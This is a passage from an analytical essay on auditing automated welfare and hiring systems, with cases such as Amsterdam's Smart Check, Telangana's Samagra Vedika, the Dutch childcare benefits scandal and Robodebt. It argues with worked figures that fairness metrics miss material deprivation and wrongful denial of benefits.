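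In mid-2023 Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 new applications in a pilot with real consequences. It flagged more people than the old process did and was hardly any better at picking out those who needed an investigation. The bias also changed direction. Smart Check now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse convincingly attributes the excess flags to training data that contained far more problem cases than the real world did, which made the threshold too low. The city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may have played a part. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15% of them overall. The rate for one sex would then be at least 22% higher than for the other by chance about one time in ten. Either way, the tests on older applications had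 not predicted what the model would do in use. Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology makes the general point in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and some colleagues wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and later told the council he would have found an algorithm with "enormous bias" very hard to justify. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Screening went back to caseworkers, although the city's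 test had found them biased too.

The clearest objection to Smart Check came from Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022 it wrote that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent and that using an algorithm on all of them was "disproportionate". That objection would apply equally to a model with identical error rates for every group. Council members and other advocates thought the city should have addressed living costs that rise faster than benefits, the duty to document every change in circumstances, and the municipality's distrust of claimants. These complaints concern money and access to benefits, which the SCP's dimensions cover but the city's bias test did not.

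The audit could not have covered them either. European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse sent its tests to city staff, who ran them and returned totals for eight ways of dividing the applicants, such as by gender or citizenship. This was an advance in access, but the totals showed only how many decisions to flag were right or wrong. Nobody could use them to work out how long a wrongly flagged applicant waited for a first payment or whether the rent went unpaid in the meantime.

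### New York's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 makes a fairness metric a legal requirement for employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* explains that these employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias, tell the public and applicants that they use it, and let applicants ask for an alternative. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

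Under the city's rules, the auditor must calculate a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two, then divide each rate by the highest one to get an "impact ratio". If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The calculation is the same as in the four-fifths rule, but the city set no minimum. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 meets the audit requirement once it publishes the figure, though rejected applicants could still sue under ordinary discrimination law.

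The audit does not include true or false positive rates. Calculating them requires knowing which rejected applicants would have done the job well, and employers do not collect that information. Auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, so the smallest groups can be missing from the results. They must report how many people they could not place in a category.

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) draw on their experience of carrying out these audits to propose a "criterion audit" in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. An independent auditor compares a system with published conditions and reaches a clear verdict on each. Under their proposal for Local Law 144, the auditor checks evidence that the company supplies about its own tests. This saves work, and Lam and colleagues argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may be unable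 to judge them impartially. They accept that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping.

An auditor could write criteria of this kind for social exclusion, for example that no more than a stated share of wrongly flagged claimants fall into rent arrears within six months. But checking the company's own evidence would not be enough, because rent arrears appear in a landlord's files, not in those of the organisation that runs the model. The auditor would need to contact the people affected directly or get access to other records.

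New York's experience also shows that a metric achieves little without enforcement. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the responsible department also had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit. Applicants therefore often did not know that a tool had screened them, which made them unlikely to complain.

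### The Dutch selectivity scan

Auditors can compare ethnic groups only if they know who belongs to which. Dutch agencies often lack that information, and it is unclear when the law allows them to use it. In 2025, the CPB, the Dutch government's economic policy bureau, developed a tool to address this problem, the Selectiviteitsscan (selectivity scan), with Statistics Netherlands and the UWV, the agency that pays unemployment benefits. The interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) describes the tool in *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, an annex to a letter to parliament.

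The scan links the UWV's data on individual claimants to microdata at Statistics Netherlands, which include sex and migration background. Researchers can then see whether an algorithm selects some groups more often than others, without the UWV holding or seeing the sensitive data. The scan can also reveal unequal treatment when employees do the selecting, so an agency can compare the algorithm with its staff, as Amsterdam did.

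The developers tried the scan on a UWV tool. According to the Algorithm Register's *Job search scan WW* entry, the tool has been in use since July 2022 and indicates whether someone on unemployment benefit needs help finding work. Selection by this tool can bring an advantage, so the error to worry about is a false negative, where a person who needs help does not get it, whereas for a welfare fraud model it is a false positive. An auditor therefore has to know what selection leads to before choosing a metric.

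An earlier CPB study, reported by the Dutch trade publication Computable, found that leaving sensitive data out of an algorithm does not always prevent discrimination. It also found that agencies can obtain a representative selection by specifying what share each group should have. Smart Check supports the first finding, since its first version was biased by nationality even though nationality was not an input.

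The ministry is looking into what it would take to offer the scan to the whole government. In its main letter, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (Ministerie van BZK, 2026), it concedes that public agencies have taken only first steps in testing for bias and do not yet test routinely. The agencies questioned for the underlying study also said that they do not mention in their decisions that an automated selection came first. A claimant who falls behind on rent after an investigation may therefore not know that an algorithm was involved, and a survey of claimants alone will miss the connection.

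The scan compares groups at the point of selection. Statistics Netherlands also holds data on income and benefits, so researchers could in principle extend the method by following the selected people to see whether their income fell. These records would cover part of two of the SCP's dimensions, material deprivation and social rights. They would contain little about friendships or norms, so an auditor would still need a questionnaire for those.

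The CPB has since warned that an algorithm that predicts well does not necessarily lead to better results for society (guidance from September 2026, summarised in Gemeente.nu's *CPB*, 2026). Its example is a municipality that bought a camera car to check parking. The car checked many more number plates than a warden on foot, found more offences and cut the cost of each check. It also led to more formal objections and more paperwork for residents, which nobody had foreseen. The CPB advises organisations to plan from the start how they will measure effects, including the data and comparison groups they will need. An audit with the SCP index would need the same preparation, although the CPB does not mention social exclusion.

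### People without a score

All these methods assume that the system has produced a result for everyone the audit should cover. Since 2023, Catherine Tucker, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has worked on cases where it has not. In *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, Tucker (2025) uses "algorithmic exclusion" to describe a system's failure to return any output about a person because it has too little data on them. She calls the gaps "data deserts" and attributes them to the same forces that put people at a disadvantage offline: no internet access, little contact with institutions that keep records, and few activities that leave a trace. Her examples include new immigrants and survivors of domestic violence who live under another name.

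In credit scoring, for example, a bureau builds a file from a person's loans, cards and repayments, and the scoring formula needs a minimum amount of history. The FICO score, widely used in the United States, requires at least one account that is six months old and some recent activity. Somebody who has always paid in cash, or who arrived in the country last month, has a "thin file" or no file. A lender that accepts only applicants with a score will turn them down, even though they have not been found uncreditworthy.

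A fairness metric can show no disparity even when a system fails to score people in one group more often than in another. Suppose a lender receives 8,000 applications from group A and 2,000 from group B. Its system cannot score 200 people in A and 500 in B, and the lender rejects them. It approves 60% of the remaining applicants in each group. An auditor who looks only at scored applicants finds that the ratio of the two approval rates is 1. If the auditor counts everyone who applied, the approval rate is 58.5% in A (4,680 of 8,000) and 45% in B (900 of 2,000). The ratio falls to 0.77, below the four-fifths threshold.

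Changing the denominator in this way requires only a record of the people for whom the system returned nothing. Tucker proposes that the law require such a record. She would have an American bill on algorithmic bias include "representation audits", which identify people who may lack the data a system needs. She would also add checks for missing data and missing output to the European Union's AI Act. Regulators would then give algorithmic exclusion the same importance as bias and discrimination.

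Her proposal is sound, but a missing score does not always do harm. A claimant whom a fraud model cannot score may escape a needless investigation, but the missing score harms them if the office investigates everyone without one. The auditor therefore has to find out what staff do when a score is missing. Some systems also hide the gap by filling in missing information with an average or a guess. The person then counts as covered, although their score is based on hardly any information about them. Counting empty outputs would miss these cases, so an auditor should check the inputs as well.

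Algorithmic exclusion is also narrower than social exclusion. A bank may refuse someone for lack of a credit file even though they own a house and have a large family nearby.

The questionnaires that could make up for the limits of fairness metrics also leave some people out, namely homeless people (0.2% of Dutch adults in 2012) and people in institutions (1.6%). These shares are small, but the 17-item index put only about 5% of adults in its highest category. If everyone in the two missing groups belonged in that category, its share would rise to about 6.7%. That is an upper limit, because some residents of institutions have enough money and plenty of company.

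An audit may miss the same people twice. Smart Check took information about an applicant's address and housing from the population register, where a homeless person's record is likely to be missing or out of date. A postal survey would not reach that person either. If an auditor used a fairness metric and a household survey together, both could look complete yet leave out the people with the least. An auditor can avoid part of this problem by sampling from the organisation's own list of applications, including those without a score, and by interviewing people in shelters and institutions.

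Smart Check's error rates would not include people who never applied, however carefully Amsterdam calculated the rates, because the model scored only applications. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to social assistance but do not claim it.

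## Access to social rights

The SCP's social rights dimension concerns what people actually obtain, so people who never claim a benefit they are entitled to can fall short on it even if no system has refused them anything. Van Bergen and colleagues describe a shortfall as an inability to exercise one's rights as a citizen. To find such shortfalls, an auditor has to trace an entitlement from the law to the person who holds it, because access can fail at several points.

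### Entitlement, decision and receipt

Entitlement is what the law grants a person in their circumstances. A decision is correct if the office applies that law to the right facts. Receipt means that the money, food or treatment reaches the person. Fairness metrics concern decisions, whereas the SCP's definition concerns receipt, and what a person receives can differ greatly from what the office decided.

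Telangana, a state in southern India, pays "Aasara" pensions to older people, widows, disabled people and several other groups. India's national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined these pensions for the three years to March 2021. Officials approved 326,112 new pensions in that time. According to CAG's *Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme*, payments had not started as the guidelines required for 98,987 (30%) of these, and eligible people waited 7 to 36 months. The state blamed its budget. In September 2020 it made an exception for 36,690 people in three districts, while others kept waiting.

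Identity checks can also prevent people from receiving a payment that has been approved. Pensioners who collect cash through the post office prove who they are with a fingerprint. About 89.5% of post office payments succeeded, compared with 99.8% of bank transfers. In March 2021 the fingerprint check failed for 9% of beneficiaries, but a local official could authorise their payments with his own fingerprint. An auditor who counted every failed fingerprint as an unpaid pension would therefore exaggerate the harm. The fallback has its own risk, since the CAG found 38 cases in which officials had drawn the pensions of people who had died.

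Pensioners who do not turn up can lose their pensions. On average, 230,000 pensions a month, or 6% of the total, were not paid out, according to CAG's *Budget and Utilisation*. After three months, the state records an absent pensioner as a "permanent migration" and stops paying. It removed 132,138 people under that heading over the three years, and only 14,196 for being ineligible. Many of those recorded as migrants had probably moved, but someone who spent three months in hospital would be recorded the same way.

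A claim can also fail between two offices that both follow their own rules. Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *Data Patching*, interviewed 41 people in Bangladesh who had trouble using one institution's records at another. Sometimes the institutions had no way to exchange or verify records. Sometimes the second institution gave the first one's records less weight, or a working connection had broken down after a change in politics, technology or rules. People responded by paying gatekeepers or collecting the same evidence again. Each institution was often working correctly by its own standards, so separate audits could find no fault with either even though the person's claim had failed. Rahman and colleagues recruited only people who had experienced such problems, so their interviews cannot show how common these problems are.

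### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance. Parents estimate their income and the hours of care they will need, receive a monthly contribution, and settle the account after the year ends. An honest mistake in the estimate can therefore leave a parent owing money.

From 2013 the authority used a risk classification model to choose which applications its staff should check. The model was trained on applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect, and it gave each new one a risk score. Its inputs included income and whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these officials received no information about why a score was high, so they had little basis for their review beyond suspicion.

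During a review, the authority could stop the payments and demand contracts, invoices and bank statements. Officials read the law as "all or nothing", so a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare bill lost the benefit for the whole year. If she had received €10,000 and could not account for €200, she could owe the full €10,000. The authority also refused many parents an affordable repayment plan because it had labelled them as acting with intent or gross negligence.

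The model was only one of the ways families came to be treated like this. The authority also investigated whole groups of parents because it suspected the childminding agency they used. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families who had lost their payments in this way, many of whom then waited far too long for a decision on their objections. The number of families affected by the scandal therefore does not show how many errors the model made.

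In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority had used nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way, and had kept data on the dual nationality of 1.4 million people years after it should have deleted them. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* (Unprecedented injustice), a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned the following month. A second parliamentary inquiry warned in 2024 that something similar could happen again.

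Early estimates put the number of affected families at around 26,000. By 2025 about 69,000 parents had asked for compensation and the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. Many were still waiting for a decision on further damages years after the government had accepted that it owed them money, so they were again entitled to money they had not received.

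Comparing selection rates by nationality could have exposed part of the discrimination, but not the all-or-nothing rule, which could ruin families of any nationality. Checking whether officials had applied the law correctly would not have exposed the rule either, because the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted their reading until October 2019. Many of the decisions were correct under the case law of 2018, so an audit that defines wrongful denial as the loss of something a person was entitled to would not have counted them. The auditor should apply the law as the courts read it at the time, but also report separately how many people lost a large sum over a small fault, because in the Dutch case that number would have been the more useful warning.

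### Samagra Vedika in Telangana

Most households that receive subsidised food in Telangana need a ration card, now usually called a food security card. A family qualifies if its annual income is below 150,000 rupees in the countryside or 200,000 in a city. It must not own a four-wheeled vehicle, and no member may have a regular job or own a business such as a shop. Officials used to check eligibility through home visits and paper documents. In 2016 the state began giving them the results of Samagra Vedika, a system that combines records from as many as 30 government databases into a profile of each person.

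Spelling differences make it difficult to link a person's records across databases. One database may list "N Radha Murali Krishna" and another "N Radha Muralee Krishna", so a program that accepts only identical spellings would miss the link. Amnesty International (2024) explains the alternative, entity resolution, which estimates how likely it is that two records belong to the same person. The software first cleans the data and sorts similar records into blocks. Without blocks, it would have to compare about 72 quadrillion pairs, drawn from the 380 million records available to the system. It then compares the records within each block on details such as name, address, date of birth and father's name, and gives each pair a score. Pairs that score above a threshold count as matches, and the software groups all the records it attributes to one person.

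The state has not published how Samagra Vedika calculates its scores, but a simple version with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose the name counts for 60% of the score and the address for 40%. A poor man and a car owner with a similar name live in the same district, so their records score 0.8 on name and 0.7 on address:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76

Another claimant really does own a car but registered it at an old address. His two records score 0.95 on name and 0.4 on address:

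0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.73

Any threshold low enough to identify the real car owner will also wrongly record the poor man as owning a car. Amnesty International argues that a government that has paid for such software to save money has a reason to set the threshold low. The argument is plausible, but only the state government and its supplier, Posidex Technologies, know what threshold they chose.

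Large families run a greater risk, because one wrong match can disqualify everyone on the card. If the software wrongly attaches a car or a job to 0.5% of people, and the errors are independent, a household of four has a 2.0% chance of losing its card (1 − 0.995⁴), and a household of 13 has a 6.3% chance.

Something close to the first example happened to Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms with 12 relatives. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), a copy of an investigation for Al Jazeera, reports that the system confused her late husband, the rickshaw puller Syed Ali, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. The authorities had cancelled her card in 2016. They took four years over her renewal application and rejected it in 2021 because of the car. With help from a charity, she traced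 the vehicle's real owner. Officials admitted the mistake but then said her family earned too much, which the journalists found was untrue. In January 2024 she was still without subsidised rice, which cost one rupee a kilogram, compared with about 40 on the market.

Officials could overrule the system if they gave reasons and evidence, but the investigation found that they often accepted its result even when claimants proved it wrong. The state's information technology secretary, Jayesh Ranjan, replied that the old inspections had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, and that checks by several departments had found the new system very accurate. Corruption under the old system was a real problem, but it does not explain why an official would keep rejecting a claim after someone had found the owner of the car.

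#### What the checks found

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food security cards between 2014 and 2019 without notifying the holders. The activist S. Q. Masood challenged the cancellations in the High Court, which dismissed the case because the pandemic lockdown had ended. On appeal, the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to conduct field verification of all the cancelled cards (*S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana*, 2022). In *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification*, Chowdhury (2022) quotes the judges as telling the state that the case was "not a luxury litigation".

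By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for re-verification and processed 205,734 of them. It approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5%. The investigation concludes that the state wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards, but the figures do not support "at least". They cover only people who applied, about a quarter of those who had lost a card. People with a good case may have been more likely to apply, which would make 7.5% too high for the whole group. The rate could also be too low, because some of the poorest may never have heard about the procedure and the administration that had cancelled the cards also judged the applications. Some families may have qualified in 2022 only because they had become poorer since losing their cards. The figures do show that thousands of families who should have had cards did not have them.

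They do not show how many of these families Samagra Vedika removed. Some cancellations came before the system existed, and the court's order mentions directives from the central government but no software. But Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* attributes the cancellations to a computer algorithm and reports that the judges heard of 17 criteria. The clearest evidence against the system comes from individual cases. The petition described about ten wrongful exclusions. The journalists visited three of the families and confirmed that the system had tagged them wrongly.

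The state has said that it links a vehicle or a house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, but has not made clear which cases it means. If it checks a million households and flags 100,000, errors in 5% of the flags would harm 5,000 households, while errors in 5% of all checks would harm 50,000.

The evidence is weaker for pensions. According to the investigation, most of the state's welfare schemes used Samagra Vedika by 2018. But the state told the CAG in June 2022 that it had no mechanism for linking the pension system with other departments' databases, and the CAG's main complaint was that too many ineligible people received pensions. The CAG compared pension records with vehicle records itself and found 5,250 pensions that the state had approved for households with a car or larger vehicle. Pensioners in Haryana, in northern India, did lose payments because of faulty data in a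 different system, a state database that wrongly listed thousands of people as dead, according to The Reporters' Collective.

#### Where the system stands now

South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* reported in January 2024 that the state was using the same technology to assess new applications, and Amnesty International still described it as a regular part of welfare administration that April. It is unclear whether the state uses it today. Siasat's *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door* describes officials visiting applicants at home to check for vehicles and examine electricity bills, a return to the kind of inspection that could have settled Bismillah Bee's case in minutes. More than 10.5 million families in Telangana now hold ration cards. Deccan Chronicle's *CM to distribute new ration cards on I-Day* reports that the state now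 requires them to verify their identity biometrically by 31 August 2026.

Another family's case in the petition shows that a correct decision may not secure a benefit. The state rejected Maher Bee's application because of a car her family did not own. Her husband could not even drive, because polio had paralysed one of his legs. In November 2023 the High Court agreed that she was eligible but said she should get a card when the government next issued them, so she went on buying her rice from dealers.

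### What the SCP's questions miss

The social rights subscale of the 17-item index has three items, which concern neighbours, housing and missed medical or dental treatment. A Dutch parent who lost childcare benefit or a Telangana family without a ration card would therefore not necessarily score badly on it. A mother who has lost a year's benefit gets the best possible score if she likes her flat, has friendly neighbours and has not missed medical or dental treatment. Her measured access to social rights would get worse if she fell out with her neighbours.

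The item on missed treatment comes closest to describing a denied service, but it is the weakest of the three. Its loading on the common exclusion score is 0.27, below the usual minimum of 0.30, but the researchers kept it. Their earlier version of the index had no question about actual access to health care.

The questions on education, legal aid, insurance, banking and help with finding a job had dropped out earlier. Van Bergen and colleagues write that when the SCP tested these forms of access, they "proved not relevant to the concept" of social exclusion, at least in the general Dutch population. The restriction to the general population is important because a rare event can devastate the people it happens to and still correlate weakly with exclusion in a general survey.

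For two yes-or-no characteristics, the correlation is

r = (c − a × b) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

where a and b are the shares of people with each characteristic and c is the share with both. Suppose an office has wrongly refused a benefit to 0.5% of adults, 5% of adults are seriously excluded, and half of those refused are among them. People who were refused are then ten times as likely to be excluded as the average adult. Yet the correlation is only (0.0025 − 0.00025) / 0.0154, or about 0.15. An item this weak would probably not survive the selection procedure. In a sample of 574, the number that van Bergen and colleagues give for the SCP's 15-item index, only about three people would have had the experience at all.

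The researchers were therefore right to drop these questions from a short survey of the whole population, but access to banking and job placement still matters in an audit because software often controls these services. Refusals are common enough to study among people whom a bank has screened or an employment office has ranked, and the auditor can count them directly.

### Measuring wrongful denial

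Four measures would cover most of what the subscale misses: the wrongful denial rate, the number of days without payment, the share of appeals that claimants win, and the share of wrongly denied people who never appeal. For example, an office receives 10,000 claims and refuses 1,000. An independent reviewer re-examines a random sample of 200 refusals and finds that 60 of the claimants were entitled to the benefit.

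The **wrongful denial rate** is then 30% of refusals, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The reviewer needs the case files and evidence from outside the system, such as a home visit or the registration papers of the supposed car, because checking only the same faulty database will confirm its mistakes. The denominator matters here too. The sample implies about 300 wrongful refusals. If the office was right to approve the other 9,000 claims, those 300 people make up only 3.2% of everyone who was entitled. An audit should give both percentages, because the office will prefer to publish the 3.2% and its critics the 30%.

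This rate leaves out claims that the office never decides. People in Telangana applied for pensions, houses and ration cards in December 2023, and the status of their applications was still unclear in August 2026 (Kumar, 2026, *Pension, Indiramma house applicants wary after 2023 applications fail to yield clarity*). An audit should treat a claim as refused once the legal deadline for a decision has passed. Cancellations can also be missing from national statistics. India's Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution told parliament in December 2024 that it held no data on ration cards cancelled because of electronic identity verification, which it leaves to the states.

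**Days without payment** can reveal such delays. The auditor needs the date the money was due and the date the claimant could spend it, which may be well after the office approved the payment. Suspensions during an investigation should also count. In Karnataka, next to Telangana, the government had flagged 2.31 million pensioners as suspect by August 2026 and suspended payments to 1.81 million of them, according to Mathrubhumi (2026). Those who are found eligible may get their arrears later, but they will have had to live without the pension in the meantime.

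Averages are a poor guide to these delays. If nine people wait 5 days and one waits a year, the mean is 41 days and the median is 5, and neither shows that someone waited a year. It is better to report how many people wait longer than 30, 90 and 365 days. The auditor also has to include open cases, because an average of completed cases would have left out Bismillah Bee, who had waited more than seven years.

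The **share of appeals won** is usually the easiest figure to obtain, since the office or the court keeps a register, and the easiest to misread. If 100 of the 1,000 refused claimants appeal and 60 win, the success rate is 60%, but this is little evidence about the 900 who did not appeal. If the office then makes appealing easier, 300 people might appeal and 120 might win. The success rate would fall to 40% although twice as many people had recovered their benefit. A low rate can also occur because the appeal body makes the same mistake as the office. A Dutch auditor in 2018 would have found judges accepting the all-or-nothing rule and could have been reassured. Offices sometimes correct a decision informally before the hearing, and an audit should count those corrections too.

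The **share who never appeal** is the most revealing of the four measures and the hardest to estimate. In the first version of the example, 900 of 1,000 people do not appeal, but many had no grounds to. The share should be calculated only among the estimated 300 who were wrongly refused. If the 60 who won are the only ones in that group who appealed, then 240, or 80%, never did. The auditor cannot identify these people from the appeals register, so has to find them in the reviewed sample and ask why they did not appeal. Some may never have received a notice, as in Telangana, where nobody applied for re-verification of about three quarters of the cancelled cards. That figure is a poor measure of how many people were wrongly excluded and did not challenge it, because it includes duplicate cards, families who had moved away and people who knew they did not qualify.

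An auditor also needs access, which is hard to get when a private company owns the software. Amnesty International spent 2023 trying to audit Samagra Vedika from outside. The state had already refused journalists the source code because Posidex had rights over it. Researchers therefore planned to feed invented records into EntityMatch, Posidex's general-purpose product, and see which ones it matched, but they could not afford to buy it. Even a successful test would have examined a related product with unknown settings. An auditor can take the measures above without the code, but needs a list of the people the office refused or cut off, permission to contact them, and enough money to check several hundred cases by hand.

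None of the four measures covers people who never claimed. To estimate their number, researchers would have to compare income and household records with the list of recipients, which Statistics Netherlands could do with data it already holds. Because this links records across databases, it can produce the same kind of error as Samagra Vedika. An error does much less harm if the office uses the result only to send a letter inviting someone to apply.

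## Material deprivation

Wrongful denial rates and days without payment measure how much money people missed and for how long, but not whether anyone skipped meals or fell behind on the rent. Those consequences count as material deprivation, and they depend on a household's reserves as well as the sum the office withheld.

### Having too little and going without

Vrooman and colleagues distinguish material deprivation from poverty. In their research, a household is poor if its disposable income, adjusted for its size, is below a national budget for a "modest but adequate" standard of living. Researchers can calculate this from tax and benefit records. To find out whether people are materially deprived, they usually have to ask them. A child, for example, might say that there was no money for a school trip.

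Income alone is a poor guide to how a family lives. Among Dutch children aged 8 to 17, living in a poor household had a correlation of only 0.11 with the overall exclusion score. When the researchers controlled for the parents' education, benefits and other characteristics, the figure fell to 0.04, which is too small to distinguish from chance. This second figure probably understates the effect of poverty, because families on benefits are often poor and the analysis attributes part of that effect to the benefits.

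Annual income can hide a period of hardship. Suppose an office that pays a woman €1,200 a month stops her payments for March and April and makes them up in June. Her income for the year is still €14,400. An auditor who checked only her annual income would find no harm, even if she had spent the spring borrowing money for food.

Welfare offices can make a similar mistake when they treat any money people receive as proof that they are better off. Gifts that protect people on low incomes from deprivation can then lead to the loss of their benefits. The European AI & Society Fund's *AI & Social Welfare* (2025) describes a case that Amnesty International documented in Serbia. In 2023 a local organisation gave a woman called Mirjana 20,000 dinars, about €170, towards her daughter's funeral. The Social Card, a government registry, recorded the donation as income, and she lost the social assistance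 she lived on.

### Equal errors and unequal arrears

In the example of the welfare office with 10,000 claimants, the model wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants in each group. Suppose the office withholds two monthly payments of €1,200 from each wrongly flagged household while it investigates. In group A, 30% of these households lack the savings to cover the gap, compared with 70% in group B. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all the households without enough savings, and no others, fall into arrears.

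| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | 7,600 | 1,900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 760 (10%) | 190 (10%) |
| Money withheld from them | €1,824,000 | €456,000 |
| Money withheld per honest claimant | €240 | €240 |
| Households in arrears | 228 | 133 |
| Share of honest claimants in arrears | 3% | 7% |

Honest claimants in group B are more than twice as likely as those in group A to end up in arrears, even though the groups look equal by false positive rate and amount of money withheld. Most of the affected households are still in group A because it is four times as large, so an auditor should report counts as well as percentages.

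The model did not cause the difference in savings, but the office chose to stop payments before it had finished investigating, and it could have found out who would struggle. If the office kept paying people during investigations, nobody in either group would fall into arrears for this reason. Changing the model would be a worse remedy. To bring arrears in group B down to 3%, the model would have to flag only about 81 honest people there instead of 190. The false positive rates would then be 10% in group A and 4.3% in group B, so the model would fail the test it now passes, and 228 households in group A would still be in arrears.

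Interviews with 100 wrongly flagged households from each group would be enough to measure the difference. The margin of error would be about nine percentage points, which is small enough to tell 30% from 70%. The auditor would have to write some of the questions, because the deprivation items in the 17-item index do not cover arrears. Before the system started, the office could also ask claimants the question from the SCP's 2012 survey about paying a sudden bill of €1,000 without borrowing. It would then know roughly how many of them could not manage without a payment.

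### Counting harm instead of errors

The example does not prove that fairness metrics are unable to detect deprivation. Somebody who favours metrics could simply weight the errors by their consequences:

arrears rate = false positive rate × share of wrongly flagged households that fall into arrears

This gives 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 for group A and 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07 for group B. The results show the same gap as the table, and auditors can compare them between groups like any other fairness metric.

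Computer scientists have been working on measures based on welfare for some years. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018), Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues start from a thought experiment associated with the philosopher John Rawls. They imagine a cautious person who has to choose between models without knowing whose place they will occupy once the model is in use. The person would rate a model by adding up everyone's benefit, b, after raising it to a power:

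W = b₁^α + b₂^α + … + bₙ^α, with α between 0 and 1

Because α is below 1, a given loss counts for more when a person has little to begin with. Suppose α is 0.5, so the formula takes square roots, and b stands for savings. Losing €2,400 lowers the formula's value from 100 to about 87 for a household with €10,000, and from 50 to 10 for a household with €2,500, a fall about three times as large.

Heidari and her co-authors' welfare formula calculates a person's benefit from the model's prediction and the correct answer, without considering savings. Two wrongly flagged claimants would therefore have the same benefit even if one had €10,000 in the bank and the other had nothing, and the measure would rate groups A and B the same. A welfare formula can detect deprivation only if it includes data about how people live.

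Hu and Chen (2020) show in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* that holding a model to a stricter standard of equality between groups can leave both groups worse off. Suppose a welfare office's model flagged 10% of honest people in group A and 15% in group B. An engineer could equalise the rates by flagging 15% in both. That would not help anyone in group B, but it would add 380 needless investigations in group A and, with the same savings as before, put 114 more households into arrears.

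In the thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) identified cases where constraints meant to make decisions fairer left some subgroups significantly worse off. Baumann argues that the right metric depends on the setting and the harm people might experience there. He also describes a system, built with the human services department of Allegheny County in the United States, that helps officials offer rental assistance proactively.

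The objection therefore refutes the claim that no fairness metric can capture deprivation, since an auditor can count arrears instead of wrong flags. But the welfare office has no figures on arrears, so somebody has to decide to collect them. The auditor can use the SCP's list of dimensions to work out what to ask about. The auditor still has to judge severity, because the arrears rate counts one late rent payment the same as an eviction.

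### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, shows how much deprivation a crude automated rule can cause. The Department of Human Services used the scheme to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid through Centrelink, its benefits service. The scheme calculated debts by division and subtraction, without machine learning.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The software spread a person's earnings evenly over the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging. It then compared the result with what the person had reported to Centrelink. If the averaged figure was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference. The department issued a debt to anyone who did not give enough information.

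The following example uses invented and simplified benefit rules. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and she loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above A$200. She reports correctly that she earns nothing. Her annual earnings are A$26,000, which the software spreads over 26 fortnights as A$1,000 each. With that income, her benefit should have been

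500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$100

The software concludes that Centrelink overpaid her by A$400 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights this makes a debt of A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

Averaging is accurate only for people whose earnings are steady. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed government data for the later public inquiry. According to ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he found that almost no claimants with income earned the same amount throughout, and that many received benefits for only part of a year.

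Claimants had to prove that the software was wrong. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking and insurance regulator, notes that the scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Some people therefore needed payslips that were several years old. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the letters did not explain how the department had calculated a debt, and that many people did not know they had one because they no longer received benefits.

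#### How many people and how much money

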